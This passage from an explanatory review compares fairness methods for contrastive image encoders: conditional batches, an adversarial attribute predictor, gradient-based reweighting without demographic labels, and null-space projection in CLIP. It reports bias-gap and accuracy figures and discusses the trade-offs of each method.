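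Most of the paper's pairs still reward the encoder for representing gender, because the positive shares the anchor's gender and many negatives don't. The paper concludes from its main theorem that training suppresses the sensitive attribute, but the theorem reverses the sign of a term from the preceding equation. With the correct sign, same-group pairs reward keeping the attribute. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

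### An adversary with few labels

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, leave the pairs unchanged and add a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding. They solve

$$
\min_{w}\max_{w'}\; L_{\text{contrastive}}(w) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D_{w'}(a \mid E_w(x))\right]
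$$

where $E_w$ is the encoder, $D_{w'}$ gives the adversary's probability for the true attribute a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The adversary improves its guesses while the encoder learns to make them fail. With enough capacity and a perfect solution to the adversarial part of the problem, the embeddings would have the same distribution for every group. In practice, an encoder may defeat this adversary and still leave information that a different classifier could find.

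Only the adversary needs sensitive labels, and Qi and colleagues gave it labels for 5% of the training images. They compared the method with SimCLR, BYOL, and a combination of SimCLR and conditional contrastive learning that used the same labels. The table again gives the gap in points, followed by accuracy.

| Training method | CelebA, attractive, by gender | UTKFace, gender, by age | UTKFace, gender, by ethnicity |
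|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 26.6 / 80.1% | 19.6 / 85.7% | 17.2 / 83.6% |
| BYOL, without negatives | 24.5 / 79.6% | 18.0 / 85.4% | 16.9 / 83.9% |
| SimCLR and conditional | 22.2 / 79.9% | 16.8 / 85.6% | 15.9 / 83.6% |
| SimCLR-style loss and adversary | 14.9 / 80.0% | 15.4 / 85.9% | 13.0 / 84.4% |

The adversary worked better than conditional training when labels were scarce. BYOL, which uses no negatives, has gaps close to SimCLR's, so negatives probably account for little of the original gap. Restricting negatives to the same gender can still help, because the encoder can then no longer use gender to solve the contrastive task.

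The 5% understates how many labels the method used. Qi and colleagues chose its settings using a validation set with both class labels and sensitive labels. On CelebA, that set contained about 20,000 images, compared with about 8,100 labelled images for the adversary.

### Reweighting without sensitive labels

Chai and Wang, in *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics*, use no sensitive labels at all. They keep a small validation set with class labels and, at each step, find the examples in it with the highest classification loss. They then compare two gradients, which are the directions in which the encoder's weights would have to change to increase a loss. One is for these validation examples and the other is for the contrastive loss of a training image. The image's weight is proportional to

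$$
\max\left(0,\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_i\right)
$$

Chai and Wang's method gives an image a large weight if learning from it would also improve performance on the validation examples the model handles worst, and no weight if it would reduce that performance. Like boosted contrastive learning and the pruning of small neurons, the method looks for neglected examples without group labels, but it links the search to a particular classification task. Chai and Wang report accuracy and fairness comparable to or better than those of earlier methods.

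The examples with the highest loss aren't necessarily from a minority group. Some may be blurred or mislabeled, so the method could focus training on bad data. It also isn't designed to remove gender from the embedding.

The methods differ most in the labels they need during training:

| Approach | Labels needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional batches | Sensitive attribute | Faces, tabular data; speech, with speaker identity as the attribute |
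| Fair supervised loss | Class and sensitive attribute | Faces, pictures of cats and dogs |
| Counterfactual positives | Sensitive attribute | Six tabular datasets |
| Cross-group positives for favourable outcomes | Class and sensitive attribute | Three tabular datasets |
| Adversary | Sensitive attribute for some images | Faces |
| Reweighting | Class labels for a small validation set | Faces, two tabular datasets |

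### Fewer negatives and more labels

Restricting negatives to one group leaves fewer of them in a mixed batch. Park and colleagues used batches of 128 photographs with two views of each, or 256 views in total. A woman labelled "attractive" would have about 125 negatives under the ordinary supervised loss but only about 47 under the fair one. Restricting by several attributes at once would leave even fewer. Two genders, seven races and five age bands make 70 groups, so a batch of 128 photographs would average fewer than two people per group.

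Conditional contrastive learning avoids the shortage by drawing each batch from a single group, which can help small groups. If a minority makes up 1% of the data and groups are chosen in proportion to their size, the share of pairs with two minority members rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The encoder is then trained far more often to tell minority faces apart, although the same few photographs will recur if the group is very small.

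Most of these methods also require someone to record or guess people's gender or race. Chai and Wang point out that European data protection law sets stricter conditions for collecting such information. Park and colleagues tested their normalised loss with sensitive labels for only 5% of the images, using a classifier to guess the rest. The gap was 18.8 points with the guessed labels and 23.4 without them, compared with 6.5 with all the original labels and 30.5 with ordinary supervised contrastive learning.

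These methods protect only the attributes that someone lists. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about other attributes, and Tsai and colleagues note that it isn't always clear which variable to restrict. Restricting one attribute could even make another more prominent, because once gender no longer separates the negatives, age or race becomes more useful for telling them apart. A possible example is the gender-corrected CLIP model, which had the most racial bias in Hamidieh and colleagues' audit.

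### CLIP, and the difference between a mother and a father

These experiments didn't train image-text encoders, although Qi and colleagues suggest that their adversary could work with CLIP's loss. Restricted batches should work in principle. If a batch contained only images of women and their captions, the model would have to match a "nurse" caption to its image from among images of women. Neither the share of nurses who are women nor the ideal score gap of 1.9 in the earlier example would then affect the loss.

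The same restriction would affect captions in which gender matters. A "mother" caption would be compared only with images of women, so training would never directly reward the model for matching it to a woman with a child rather than to a man with one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' objection to making CLIP blind to gender applies here too.

A correction after training can be more selective. Han and colleagues mention null space projection, which removes the part of an embedding that reveals the attribute. In the simplest case, with a single gender direction g of length 1, an embedding v becomes

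$$
v' = v - (v\cdot g)\,g
$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, "nurse" was at (0.3, 0.95), with a similarity of 0.91 to the woman in scrubs and 0.61 to the man. Projection moves the word to (0, 0.95), and both similarities become 0.76. The image embeddings don't change, so the model can still find pictures of women. But if "mother" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "father" at (−0.6, 0.8), projection moves both to (0, 0.8), and the model can no longer distinguish them.

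Removing one direction also leaves correlates of the attribute in other directions. Corrections inside a trained CLIP model can have side effects. For example, accuracy on nurses dropped when Yasser and colleagues disabled four attention heads. Projecting only selected words leaves the image encoder unchanged, but engineers then have to decide which words should keep their association with gender, and people using a search engine will type many words that the engineers didn't consider.
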